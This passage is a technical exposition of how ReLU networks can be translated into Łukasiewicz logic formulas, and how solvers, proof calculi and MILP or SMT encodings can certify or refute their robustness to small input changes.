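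The side formula for 1/255, which 8-bit pixel values require, contains the multiple 254Z. Written out in full, a multiple has a length proportional to the number itself, which is exponential in its number of digits. Preto and Finger avoid this by doubling. They add variables ξ0, ξ1, ξ2, … with the side formulas

- ξ0 ↔ Z
- ξₖ ↔ ξₖ₋₁ ⊕ ξₖ₋₁

so that the variables take the values z, 2z, 4z and so on, capped at 1. Since 254 = 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128, the formula ξ1 ⊕ … ⊕ ξ7 has the same value as 254Z. Eight variables and seven doublings replace 254 copies. The caps do no harm because the total stops at 1 anyway.

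The logic ℝŁ extends Łukasiewicz logic with multiplication by any fixed real number from 0 to 1, and its formulas express the continuous piecewise linear functions with real coefficients. A stored network does not strictly need this extension, because computers store weights as binary fractions. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) drop the requirement that the network's values lie between 0 and 1. They use Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every fraction from 0 to 1 to Łukasiewicz logic, and prove that it has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights, once the range from −k to k is mapped linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. If the logic also has a connective that multiplies two truth values, it covers expressions that multiply variables together, such as ReLU(x + xy) + y, which no ReLU network computes exactly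 because it isn't piecewise linear. ReLU–TId networks need none of these additions once side formulas are available.

### Listing the linear pieces

The oldest of Preto and Finger's three constructions starts from the linear pieces of the network's function, regardless of how the network computes them. It first converts the network into a regional format, a list of pairs ⟨p, Ω⟩ where Ω is a flat-sided region of inputs and p is the linear function the network computes there.

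*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that builds this list by going through the activation patterns. Each hidden neuron has two possible states and the output neuron has three, since TId can raise its total to 0, leave it unchanged or lower it to 1. Each neuron's state adds one or two linear inequalities on the inputs, and together the states determine both the region and its linear function. A network with k hidden neurons and one output neuron has 3·2ᵏ activation patterns.

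E has 12 combinations, but only four of them give a region with any area:

| First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output total | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | unchanged | x2 ≥ x1 + 1/2 | 1/2 |
| inactive | active | unchanged | 4/3·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 + 1/2 | x1 − x2 + 1 |
| active | active | unchanged | 7/6·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 4/3·x1 | 7/3·x1 − 2x2 + 1 |
| active | active | lowered to 1 | x2 ≤ 7/6·x1 | 1 |

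The other eight are empty or consist of a single point or line. In particular, the first neuron can't be active while the second is inactive, because this would require x1 to be at least 3/2.

The next step turns the list into one expression. For each region Ωⱼ, take the minimum of all the pieces that are at or above pⱼ throughout Ωⱼ, including pⱼ itself. Then take the maximum of these minima over all regions. For E, after removing duplicates, this gives

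max(1/2, min(1, x1 − x2 + 1), min(1, 7/3·x1 − 2x2 + 1)).

This is called a lattice representation because maximum and minimum are the two operations of a lattice in the mathematical sense. Łukasiewicz logic has the connectives ∨ for maximum and ∧ for minimum, so the only remaining step is to represent each truncated piece as described above. The example network has two regions, one on each side of the line x1 = x2, and its pieces are 1 − x1 + x2 and 1 − x2 + x1. Truncating them gives the truth functions of X1 → X2 and X2 → X1. Both regions give the minimum of these two functions, so the resulting formula is (X1 → X2) ∧ (X2 → X1), which is X1 ↔ X2.

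The expression is correct only if the minimum for one region never exceeds the network's output in another. The lattice property ensures this by requiring that, for any two different regions Ωᵢ and Ωⱼ, some piece pₖ is at or below pᵢ throughout Ωᵢ and at or above pⱼ throughout Ωⱼ. The minimum for Ωⱼ includes pₖ because pₖ is at or above pⱼ on Ωⱼ. That minimum therefore cannot exceed the network's output on Ωᵢ, where the output is pᵢ and pₖ is at or below it.

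If no such piece exists, the maximum can be too high. It can never be too low, because each minimum equals the network's output in its own region. An overestimate is dangerous for certification because the conclusion of the robustness entailment requires only that the second output be at least 1/2, so a formula whose value is too high could certify a network that is not robust. Splitting the region responsible along the line where the two pieces cross corrects the error. Preto and Finger cite a theorem that repeated splitting always succeeds eventually, but each split adds to the list.

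Building the expression for m regions requires solving m² linear programs, because checking whether one piece is above another over a region means minimising their difference there. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. Counting the violations of the lattice property requires solving up to 2m³ more linear programs.

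The number of regions is usually far below 3·2ᵏ, because the algorithm can abandon a pattern as soon as its inequalities contradict each other. In the 2025 paper, Preto and Finger generated 1,100 random networks. With 50 hidden neurons there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations, but no network in the study had more than 1,852 regions. That network had five hidden layers of ten neurons. Networks with ten layers of five neurons never had more than 228 regions, so wide layers led to many more regions than depth did. Only one of the 1,100 networks violated the lattice property, in 36 pairs among its 91 regions.

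### Certifying from minima and maxima

A network in this form is easy to certify, even without logic. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi did this in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), which Preto and Finger cite as an example of verification with lattice representations.

Applying the construction to 1 − f and subtracting the result from 1 expresses the output f as a minimum of several maxima of linear functions. A positive decision survives if the lowest output over all permitted inputs is at least 1/2. Minimising each maximum separately and taking the smallest result gives this lowest output exactly, without examining activation patterns. When the permitted inputs form a box, each minimisation is a single linear program that finds the lowest number t that is at or above all the linear functions for some input in the box.

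For the example network, f is the minimum of two linear functions, 1 − x1 + x2 and 1 − x2 + x1. If each input can change by at most ε from (0.6, 0.5), with ε small enough to keep the inputs in range, the lowest values of these functions are 0.9 − 2ε and 1.1 − 2ε. The smaller one is at least 1/2 exactly when ε ≤ 0.2, which is the bound found by hand at the start. The difficulty lies in obtaining the list of linear pieces, which can be exponentially long.

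### Splitting each neuron

A translation that follows the network's own layers never needs that list. Zhang and Bölcskei write a formula for each neuron and then combine the formulas in the same way as the network combines the neurons. The obstacle is that a hidden ReLU can output more than 1, which no formula can. So they replace each ReLU with truncated neurons whose outputs add up to the original output. In Preto and Finger's version, a neuron with the total z and the maximum output M becomes ⌊M⌋ + 1 neurons, where ⌊M⌋ is M rounded down:

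ReLU(z) = TId(z) + TId(z − 1) + … + TId(z − ⌊M⌋)

Each truncated neuron accounts for one unit of the output. Every neuron in the next layer receives all these outputs, each multiplied by the original weight.

In E, the first hidden neuron has M = 4/3, which it reaches at (1, 0), and the second has M = 3/2 at the same input. Both therefore become two neurons:

- TId(4/3·x1 − x2) and TId(4/3·x1 − x2 − 1)
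- TId(x1 − x2 + 1/2) and TId(x1 − x2 − 1/2)

The output neuron adds the four values and the bias 1/2. At (1, 0), the first pair gives 1 and 1/3, and the second gives 1 and 1/2.

If the coefficients are whole numbers, Zhang and Bölcskei find the formula of a truncated neuron by removing one copy of a variable at a time. Let g be the neuron's total with one x1 taken away. Then

TId(g + x1) = (TId(g) ⊕ x1) ⊙ TId(g + 1).

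For TId(2x − 1), g is x − 1, so TId(g) is 0, TId(g + 1) is x, and the formula is X ⊙ X. Each step leaves two smaller functions to translate, so the formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 variable occurrences, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The example network needs no splitting, because neither hidden neuron exceeds 1. (The rule ⌊M⌋ + 1 would add a second neuron to each, but its output would always be 0.) The hidden neurons have the formulas X1 ⊖ X2 and X2 ⊖ X1. The output neuron computes TId(1 − y1 − y2), where y1 and y2 are the hidden outputs, and its formula is ¬(Y1 ⊕ Y2). Substituting the hidden formulas into it gives

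¬((X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1)).

This formula differs from X1 ↔ X2 but has the same truth function. The choice of formula affects the quick estimate in the previous section, which counts how often each variable occurs. Here each variable occurs twice instead of three times, so the guaranteed bound rises from 1/24 to 1/16. The true bound is 1/8 for both formulas because it depends only on the truth function.

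Zhang and Bölcskei show that networks computing the same function can yield formulas of very different lengths. They use the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Its formula is (X ⊕ X) ⊙ ¬(X ⊙ X). Applying the function s times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2ˢ linear pieces. A deep network can compute the sawtooth by repeating the hat function layer after layer, and the formula extracted from it has 4ˢ variable occurrences. A network with one hidden layer can also compute the sawtooth, but its formula has on the order of 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹ occurrences. For s = 4, the deep network's formula has 256 occurrences, while the other has roughly four billion.

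Even 4ˢ is more than necessary. It arises because X occurs four times in the formula for the hat, and each substitution copies the whole previous formula into all four places. When Preto and Finger adapted the method to plain logic with side formulas, they gave each neuron's output its own variable Hₙ. The linking formula φₙ ↔ Hₙ sets this variable equal to the output, and the next layer uses Hₙ in place of φₙ. The sawtooth then takes s short formulas, one for each application of the hat.

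The remaining problem is the number of truncated neurons. Consider a network with ten inputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer, where all the weights are 1 and all the biases are 0. The maximum output is 10 in the first hidden layer, 100 in the second and 100,000 in the fifth, so every neuron in the fifth layer becomes 100,001 neurons. In general, a neuron with maximum output M becomes ⌊M⌋ + 1 neurons, a number that can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write M.

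### Rescaling each neuron

Preto and Finger's polynomial-size construction (2026) avoids this growth by scaling down each hidden neuron instead of splitting it as the compositional method does. It replaces a hidden neuron ReLU(z) with a single neuron TId(z/M), where M is the maximum output of the original neuron. The new neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the corresponding weights in the next layer are multiplied by M to cancel the division. The network therefore computes the same function with the same number of neurons. A neuron whose maximum is 0 always outputs 0 and needs no division.

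The construction works through the layers in order, and by the time it reaches a layer, all the inputs to that layer lie between 0 and 1. A neuron's largest possible total is then its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, and M is this number, or 0 if the number is negative. M is an interval bound of the kind used in interval bound propagation. In later layers, it may be higher than any value the neuron reaches, since the previous layer may be unable to produce the inputs that give the largest total. The cancellation still works because it only requires M to be an upper bound.

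For E, dividing by 4/3 and 3/2 gives the hidden neurons

- t1 = TId(x1 − 3/4·x2)
- t2 = TId(2/3·x1 − 2/3·x2 + 1/3)

and the output becomes TId(4/3·t1 + 3/2·t2 + 1/2). At (1/8, 1/2), t1 is 0 and t2 is 1/12, so the output is again 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8.

Every neuron now computes a truncated linear function, so side formulas can represent it. With fewer linking variables than in the published construction, the whole translation of E is short enough to write out:

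| Part of the network | Side formulas |
|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 4Z ↔ X2, Z → 1/4, H1 ↔ (X1 ⊖ 3Z) |
| Second hidden neuron | 3U1 ↔ X1, U1 → 1/3, 3U2 ↔ X2, U2 → 1/3, H2 ↔ ((2U1 ⊕ 1/3) ⊖ 2U2) |
| Fractions for the output | 3V ↔ H1, V → 1/3, 2W ↔ H2, W → 1/2 |

These and the formulas for the constants make up Φ, and φ is 4V ⊕ 3W ⊕ 1/2. Because φ contains no subtraction, it does not need the division by β.

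In the network with ten neurons per layer, the value M = 100,000 now requires 17 binary digits instead of 100,001 neurons. Preto and Finger prove that the method's running time and the total length of the formulas are polynomial in the size of the network, measured by the number of digits in its weights and biases plus the length of the description of its connections. For the example network, where M is 1 for both hidden neurons, the method changes nothing. It sets H1 equal to X1 ⊖ X2 and H2 equal to X2 ⊖ X1, and the output formula is ¬(H1 ⊕ H2).

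### Experiments with the three constructions

Preto and Finger implemented all three constructions in C++ and ran them on random networks with one output. They generated each weight and bias by adding −1, 0 or 1 to a random number between 0 and 1.

The first comparison used 700 networks with five hidden layers and one to seven neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer. The compositional method was much faster than the regional one, but its formulas were longer. The polynomial method was faster than both and produced shorter formulas. The regional method is probably slow because of its m² linear programs, while the many extra neurons hinder the compositional method.

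Three of the 700 networks violated the lattice property, and all three had seven neurons per layer. In one of them, 387 of the 156² ordered pairs of regions violated it. This rate is low, but a certificate should not depend on violations being rare. Anyone who uses the regional method would also have to check for violations, which can add noticeably to the running time on larger networks.

Preto and Finger tested only the compositional and polynomial methods on a second set of networks, which had up to 20 neurons per layer. The number of neurons created by splitting rose steeply with the width of the layers, and the gap between the two methods widened. They then tested the polynomial method alone on networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 neurons. It took less than five seconds on average even for the largest networks, which had 500 hidden neurons. Drawing the whole-number part of the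 weights from a different range did not affect the time or the length.

These figures measure only how long it takes to write the formulas down. They don't include the time needed to prove anything with them, which is a separate and much harder computation. The networks were also random, and trained weights may behave differently, although the guarantee of polynomial size covers them too.

The theorem assumes exact fractions, but the program stores weights as floating-point numbers and uses floating-point arithmetic to divide and multiply by M. When it needs a fraction, it uses a nearby one whose numerator and denominator are below a fixed limit. The formulas therefore represent a close approximation of the original network, and a proof about them strictly applies only to that approximation.

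An error bound can close this gap. Suppose the represented function g differs from the network f by at most η at every input. If g(x) ≥ a/b − η guarantees g(x′) ≥ 1/2 + η for every x′ within ε of x, then f is robust with the original threshold a/b, because f(x) ≥ a/b implies the condition on g and the conclusion about g implies f(x′) ≥ 1/2. This reduces the margin between the two thresholds by 2η. The program could also avoid the rounding by increasing M to a power of two, since M only has to be an upper bound and scaling by a power of two changes no digits of a binary fraction. Doubling then keeps even large denominators short. Rounding when the computer runs the network itself is a further problem, which also affects other certification methods.

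### Different networks with the same function

Each construction gives a different formula for the same network, and different networks can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular Automata, Many-Valued Logic, and Deep Neural Networks*, note that one can also lengthen a network indefinitely by adding layers that compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

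Two networks can compute the same function even when changes within a single layer cannot turn one into the other. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both compute TId(x), but the first has two hidden layers and the second has one. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, account for all these cases for ReLU networks with outputs between 0 and 1, apart from some degenerate ones. They show that two networks with whole-number weights compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps. The same result holds for rational weights when the axioms for division are added, and for real weights when the axioms for multiplication by real numbers are added.

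The logical part of the method relies mainly on a completeness theorem that C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s. By this theorem, any two formulas with the same truth function can be derived from each other. Zhang and Bölcskei extend this result to networks. They represent a network as a graph that keeps its layers, with a formula at each node, and show how to rewrite the graph and turn the result back into a network. The intermediate graphs in a derivation need not correspond to any network.

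Their pruning example starts with a network whose formula is

(X ⊙ Y) ⊕ ((¬X ⊙ Y) ⊙ (X ⊙ ¬Y)).

The order and grouping of terms in a strong conjunction do not matter, so the part after ⊕ can be rearranged to contain X ⊙ ¬X, which is always 0. The whole part is therefore 0, and the formula reduces to X ⊙ Y. In the network, one neuron replaces three hidden neurons and the output neuron.

The two formulas for the example network are a small example of the same thing. Moving the negation inwards turns ¬((X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1)) into (X1 → X2) ⊙ (X2 → X1), whereas X1 ↔ X2 is (X1 → X2) ∧ (X2 → X1). Strong conjunction (⊙) and minimum (∧) usually have different values, but they agree here because one of the two implications always has the value 1, and both connectives then return the value of the other implication.

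Robustness is a property of the function a network computes, so a certificate for one network also holds for every network whose formula can be derived from the first network's formula. An engineer could in principle use the axioms to simplify a network, certify the smaller one and apply the certificate to the original. However, Chang's theorem gives no method for finding a derivation and no limit on the number of steps.

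## Proving or refuting the entailment

A single valuation is enough to refute a robustness entailment, whereas a proof must show that none of the infinitely many possible valuations refutes it. The example network with the threshold at 3/4 shows both outcomes.

With ε = 3/20, the following values refute the entailment:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | X1 = 0.50 | X2 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
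| Changed input | X1′ = 0.65 | X2′ = 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each coordinate moves by exactly 0.15 and the original output is exactly 3/4, so every premise has the value 1. The conclusion, 1/2 → φ′, has the value 0.95. The values of X1′ and X2′ are an adversarial example, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on both inputs. This check doesn't depend on the tool that found the valuation, and it also exposes any rounding error from translating the network.

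With ε = 1/10, the entailment holds. Suppose some valuation satisfied the premises but not the conclusion. Then x1′ and x2′ would differ by more than 1/2, and one of them would be the larger. If x1′ is larger, the premises give three inequalities:

- x1′ − x1 ≤ 1/10
- x1 − x2 ≤ 1/4
- x2 − x2′ ≤ 1/10

Adding them gives x1′ − x2′ ≤ 0.45, which contradicts the assumption. If x2′ is larger, the same argument works with the coordinates swapped. The changed inputs therefore differ by at most 0.45, and the output stays at or above 0.55.

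Every valid robustness entailment has a proof of this kind. Each ⊕ in the formulas either reaches its cap of 1 or does not. A branch fixes one of these cases for every ⊕, which makes all the values linear functions of the variables. If the resulting inequalities have no common solution, then by Farkas's lemma some of them can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction. In the example, all the multipliers are 1. A complete proof lists the branches with the multipliers for each, and k occurrences of ⊕ can produce up to 2ᵏ branches.

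The same division into branches shows that every failed entailment has a counterexample whose values are all rational. Within a branch, the valuations that satisfy the premises form a region with flat sides, and the conclusion takes its lowest value at a corner of that region. The coordinates of a corner solve linear equations with whole-number coefficients, so they are rational. A tool that works with exact fractions can therefore represent a counterexample to any failed entailment.

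### Axioms and completeness

Łukasiewicz logic also has proofs in the traditional sense, which derive formulas from axioms. Four schemes are enough, where φ, ψ and χ stand for any formulas:

1. φ → (ψ → φ)
2. (φ → ψ) → ((ψ → χ) → (φ → χ))
3. ((φ → ψ) → ψ) → ((ψ → φ) → φ)
4. (¬φ → ¬ψ) → (ψ → φ)

The only rule is modus ponens: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.

Scheme 3 is valid because (φ → ψ) → ψ has the value max(a, b), which does not depend on the order of a and b. Scheme 2 is valid by a triangle inequality. An implication φ → ψ falls short of 1 by max(0, a − b), and φ → χ never falls short by more than φ → ψ and ψ → χ do together. Applying scheme 2 twice along the chain X1′, X1, X2, X2′ shows that X1′ → X2′ falls short of 1 by at most 1/10 + 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.45, the sum from the first branch above.

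All the axioms are valid and modus ponens preserves the value 1, so every provable formula is valid. By Chang's completeness theorem, every valid formula also has a proof. To extend this to entailments, let A be the minimum of finitely many premises and C the conclusion. As shown earlier, A entails C exactly when Aⁿ → C is valid for some n. If the entailment holds, this implication therefore has a proof. A proof may use its premises any number of times, so we can derive Aⁿ from them, and modus ponens then gives C.

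The extension fails when there are infinitely many premises. For example, the premises ¬X → Y and nX → Y for every n = 1, 2, 3, … together entail Y. If x is 0, the first premise makes y equal to 1, and if x is positive, some multiple nX has value 1, so y must again be 1. But a proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the premises, say those with n up to N. All of these hold when x = 1/(N + 1) and y = N/(N + 1), so they do not entail Y. Robustness entailments avoid this problem because a network has finitely many neurons and so needs only finitely many premises.

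Nobody searches for robustness proofs in this calculus. To obtain C by modus ponens, a program needs some formula B such that both B and B → C have proofs. B can be any formula, even one with variables that don't occur in C, so there are infinitely many candidates at every step. A program could alternate between listing proofs and listing rational valuations. It would eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, but this procedure gives no useful bound on the running time.

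### Calculi that end in linear inequalities

Practical calculi have rules that only break a formula into its parts. George Metcalfe, Nicola Olivetti and Dov Gabbay published such a calculus for Łukasiewicz logic in 2005. It uses hypersequents, which are series of sequents separated by vertical bars. A sequent is written Γ ⊢ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas. It holds under a valuation if the values of the formulas on the left fall short of 1 by at least as much in total as those on the right. A hypersequent is valid if, under every valuation, at least one of its sequents holds.

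Implication has two rules, one for each side:

- To prove Γ ⊢ φ → ψ, Δ, prove both Γ ⊢ Δ and Γ, φ ⊢ ψ, Δ.
- To prove Γ, φ → ψ ⊢ Δ, prove the hypersequent Γ ⊢ Δ | Γ, ψ ⊢ φ, Δ.

The shortfall of φ → ψ is the larger of 0 and the shortfall of ψ minus that of φ. When the implication is on the right, the left side has to cover both numbers, which gives two tasks. When it is on the left, covering the right side with either number is enough, which gives two alternatives. Negation needs no rule of its own, because ¬φ has the same value as the implication from φ to a constant with the value 0.

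The proof of the first axiom scheme, ⊢ φ → (ψ → φ), illustrates the rules. The rule for the right side reduces it to the empty sequent, which holds because 0 ≥ 0, and φ ⊢ ψ → φ. Applying the same rule to the second sequent gives φ ⊢, whose right side is empty, and φ, ψ ⊢ φ. Both hold because shortfalls are never negative.

Each step removes a connective, so the process must end with hypersequents that contain only variables and constants. Each of these is a set of alternative linear inequalities, and a linear program checks whether some valuation violates every inequality in the set. If no such valuation exists for any of the hypersequents, the formula is valid. Otherwise, the solution of the linear program is a counterexample.

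This calculus tests validity, so applying it directly to a robustness entailment would require the n in Aⁿ → C, which is not known in advance. A tableau does not need n. It starts from the assumption that a counterexample exists, with every premise at 1 and the conclusion below 1, and derives the consequences for the subformulas, branching wherever there are several possibilities.

Reiner Hähnle's 1994 method attaches numerical bounds to the formulas in a tableau and replaces branches with binary (0-or-1) variables. This turns the whole tableau into one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (Castro, 2026) restates Hähnle's rule for an implication with an upper bound u. The rule introduces one binary variable, because the bound restricts the two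 sides of the implication only if u is below 1. A lower bound l is simpler because it means 1 − a + b ≥ l, which is already linear, where a and b are the truth values of the left and right sides.

This difference explains why the proof for ε = 1/10 needed only two branches. The closeness and threshold premises put lower bounds on implications, so they required no case distinction. Assuming that the conclusion fails puts an upper bound on the minimum of two implications, so the proof needed a branch for each.

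### Short refutations and long proofs

Daniele Mundici proved in 1987 that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete and validity is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Complete problems are the hardest in their class.

Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is at least as hard as in ordinary logic because a formula can force its variables to be 0 or 1. If X has the value x, then X ∨ ¬X has the value max(x, 1 − x), which is 1 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring X ∨ ¬X to have the value 1 for every variable X therefore turns any satisfiability problem of ordinary logic into one of Łukasiewicz logic.

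The problem is also no harder than that. This is less obvious because truth values range over infinitely many numbers, so we must show that some satisfying valuation has fractions short enough to write down. A bound on the denominators guarantees this. A satisfiable formula with n variables and m variable occurrences has a branch that contains a satisfying valuation. Within that branch, each subformula is a linear function with whole-number coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most m. A corner of the region of satisfying valuations solves n equations with such coefficients. By Cramer's rule, its coordinates have a common denominator equal to the determinant of the system, which is at most mⁿ.

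With 10 variables and 100 occurrences, for example, the denominator is at most 10²⁰. There are too many fractions with denominators up to that size to try them all, but each denominator fits into 67 binary digits. The valuation is therefore short enough to serve as evidence, and checking it only requires evaluating the formula. The same argument bounds the size of a counterexample to an entailment from finitely many premises, so deciding such entailments is also coNP-complete.

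These classes measure difficulty by the length of the formula, and the translation by Preto and Finger produces a formula of length polynomial in the size of the network. Every ReLU–TId network that is not robust therefore has an adversarial example whose description is also polynomial in the size of the network.

In any proof system, some robust networks probably have only very long certificates. If every valid entailment had a short proof that could be checked quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how long the proofs are for trained networks.

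### Reduction to finitely many truth values

If all the values in a valuation have the common denominator k, then so do the values of all formulas, because applying ¬ or ⊕ to values in {0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1} gives another value in that set. Because denominators are bounded, finite sets of truth values can replace the infinite one. Stefano Aguzzoli and Agata Ciabattoni developed this reduction in *Finiteness in infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic*. They need only one sufficiently large set for validity, with a size that depends only on the formula's length, but several for entailment.

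If a valuation gives a formula a value below 1, nearby valuations do too, and a fine enough grid of fractions contains one of them. But the premises that define constants in a robustness entailment can hold only at isolated points, which a grid may miss however fine it is. For example, Z ↔ ¬Z holds only at z = 1/2, so no valuation with an odd denominator satisfies it, however large the denominator. A search restricted to odd denominators would find no counterexample to any entailment with this premise, and so would accept even the invalid ones.

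The counterexample for ε = 3/20 has the common denominator 20, so a program that tried all 21 values for each of the four input variables would find it among 194,481 combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical tools pass the finite problem to a constraint solver instead. Castro reports that a 2012 solver by Schockaert, Janssen and Vermeir handles formulas of reasonable size but scales badly on some others, such as unsatisfiable ones. This is a serious weakness for certification, because a robust network corresponds to an unsatisfiable set of constraints. Another approach from the same year searches for satisfying valuations with evolutionary algorithms, but it cannot produce a certificate because the search is incomplete.

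### Encoding the connectives for a MILP solver

Every formula reduces to ¬ and ⊕, so a MILP encoding needs constraints only for these two. Each subformula gets a variable for its value. Negation is the linear equation z = 1 − x. For z = x ⊕ y, one binary variable b and four inequalities are enough:

- z ≤ x + y
- z ≤ 1
- z ≥ b
- z ≥ x + y − b

If b = 0, the first and last inequalities give z = x + y, and the second then requires x + y ≤ 1. If b = 1, the second and third give z = 1, and the first then requires x + y ≥ 1. So z is always min(1, x + y). When x + y = 1, both values of b give z = 1.

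The entailment fails if the conclusion can be less than 1 when every premise has value 1. MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so the solver instead finds the minimum value of φ′ with every premise fixed at 1. The entailment holds exactly when this minimum is at least 1/2. For the example network with the threshold at 3/4, the minimum is 3/4 − 2ε for ε up to 3/8, so it reaches 1/2 at the known bound, ε = 1/8. The minimum also shows how close the network comes to changing its decision.

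A solver can usually avoid trying every combination of the binary variables. It first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program called the relaxation. The minimum of the relaxation is never above the true minimum, so a value of at least 1/2 proves the entailment. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, and solves the relaxation again in each case. It stops exploring a case once the minimum there is at least 1/2.

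The relaxation can be very loose. When b can take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities allow z to be as low as (x + y)/2, whereas the true value is min(1, x + y). Take the formula ¬((X1′ ⊖ X2′) ⊕ (X2′ ⊖ X1′)) for the example network, at x1′ = x2′ = 1/2. The true value of both differences is 0, so the output is 1. In the relaxation, each difference can be as high as 1/2, so their sum can be 1 and the output can be 0. This happens even with ε = 0, so the relaxation alone cannot certify any robustness here. Fixing the binary variables at 0 or 1 restores the exact values.

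The choice of formula also affects the amount of work. The formula above contains ⊕ three times once ⊖ is written out, so each copy of the network needs three binary variables. X1 ↔ X2 needs four binary variables if it is expanded by its definition and each repeated subformula is encoded once. A direct encoding of the network would need only two, one for each ReLU. Arithmetic solvers also accept 1/8 as a number, so the formulas that fix the constants are unnecessary. Removing these extra variables and formulas brings the encoding close to those in solvers built for networks.

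Castro's solver, SATFuL, uses a different encoding with one binary variable s per implication. If a and b are now the values of the two sides, the constraints are

- s ≥ a − b
- 1 − s ≥ b − a
- z = (1 − s) + s(1 − a + b).

When a exceeds b, the first constraint makes s equal to 1, and z is 1 − a + b. When b exceeds a, the second makes s equal to 0, and z is 1. The same constraints therefore cover both lower and upper bounds, but they include a product of two variables and so require a solver for nonlinear problems. Castro proves that the solutions of the constraints correspond exactly to the satisfying valuations, so a solution for a robustness problem gives an adversarial example.

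The proof assumes that the arithmetic solver makes no errors. Castro notes that Gurobi and SCIP, two solvers of this kind, calculate with finite precision and may fail to find certain solutions. This makes a satisfiability solver incomplete. The effect on certification is worse, because a missed solution is a missed adversarial example, so the method is no longer sound. For instance, the example network at ε = 1/8 + 10⁻⁹ has a lowest output of 1/2 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it is not robust, but a solver that tolerates errors of one in a million could certify it as robust. Exact arithmetic, which Castro says Yices uses, avoids this problem. Requiring a minimum output slightly above 1/2 also helps, if the solver's error has a reliable bound.

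### The SMT encoding

*Building Automated Theorem Provers for Infinitely-Valued Logics with Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers* (Ansótegui, Bofill and colleagues, 2012) proposed a more direct encoding for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver combines a solver for ordinary logic with one for a particular kind of mathematics, here linear inequalities over the real numbers. Its input language has an if-then-else function, which can express every connective without binary variables.

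*SAT and SMT Technology for Many-Valued Logics*, by Ansótegui, Bofill and colleagues, gives code that defines the minimum of x and y as "if x > y then y, else x". Strong disjunction is the minimum of 1 and x + y, and strong conjunction is the maximum of 0 and x + y − 1. The code declares each variable as a real number between 0 and 1, and the solver checks whether the formula can have a value below 1. SMT solvers accept this strict inequality directly. If the solver finds the constraints unsatisfiable, the formula is valid. Checking an entailment takes one more line per premise, requiring the premise to have value 1.

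The logical part of the solver chooses the outcome of each if-then-else condition, and the arithmetic part checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If they don't, the arithmetic part returns a set of inequalities that contradict each other, and the logical part never tries that combination again. For the example network at ε = 1/10, the three inequalities in the first branch contradict x1′ − x2′ > 1/2. The solver can then reject every other case that contains these four inequalities. In a larger network, one such conflict may eliminate many cases.

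Ansótegui and colleagues ran this method with the SMT solver Z3 and compared it with three earlier provers: Hähnle's, a tableau prover by Olivetti, and a hypersequent prover by Ciabattoni, Fermüller and Metcalfe. One of the two test formulas was (A ∨ B)ⁿ → (Aⁿ ∨ Bⁿ), which is valid for every n. The table gives the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| n | Hähnle | Olivetti | Ciabattoni, Fermüller and Metcalfe | SMT |
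|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 3,578 | 462 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 12 | over an hour | over an hour | 149 | 0.04 |
| 500 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour | 288 |

The gap is very large, but it is due to the software as well as the methods. The three older provers ran in the programming language Prolog with a general library for linear constraints, while Z3 is a mature solver. The formulas also have only two variables and become harder by getting longer, whereas a robustness entailment has at least two variables for every input and usually several for every neuron.

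### Random formulas and network formulas

Castro's more recent tests reverse the ranking on Łukasiewicz formulas. He generated 200 random problems with 10 to 40 variables and 100 constraints each. Each constraint sets a lower and an upper bound on the value of a random formula built from strong conjunctions and negations. SATFuL with the commercial solver Gurobi was the fastest option overall, taking 0.11 seconds on average. Another MILP-based tool, fuzzyDL, took 3.74 seconds with the same solver and gave the same answer as SATFuL on every problem. The SMT solver Yices did well with few variables but slowed down at 20 to 30.

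SATFuL performed much worse with SCIP, an open-source solver, even though the encoding was the same. It was slower than all the other options and failed to solve 22 of the 200 problems in time. So neither MILP nor SMT is clearly better, and the quality of the solver may matter more than the choice between them.

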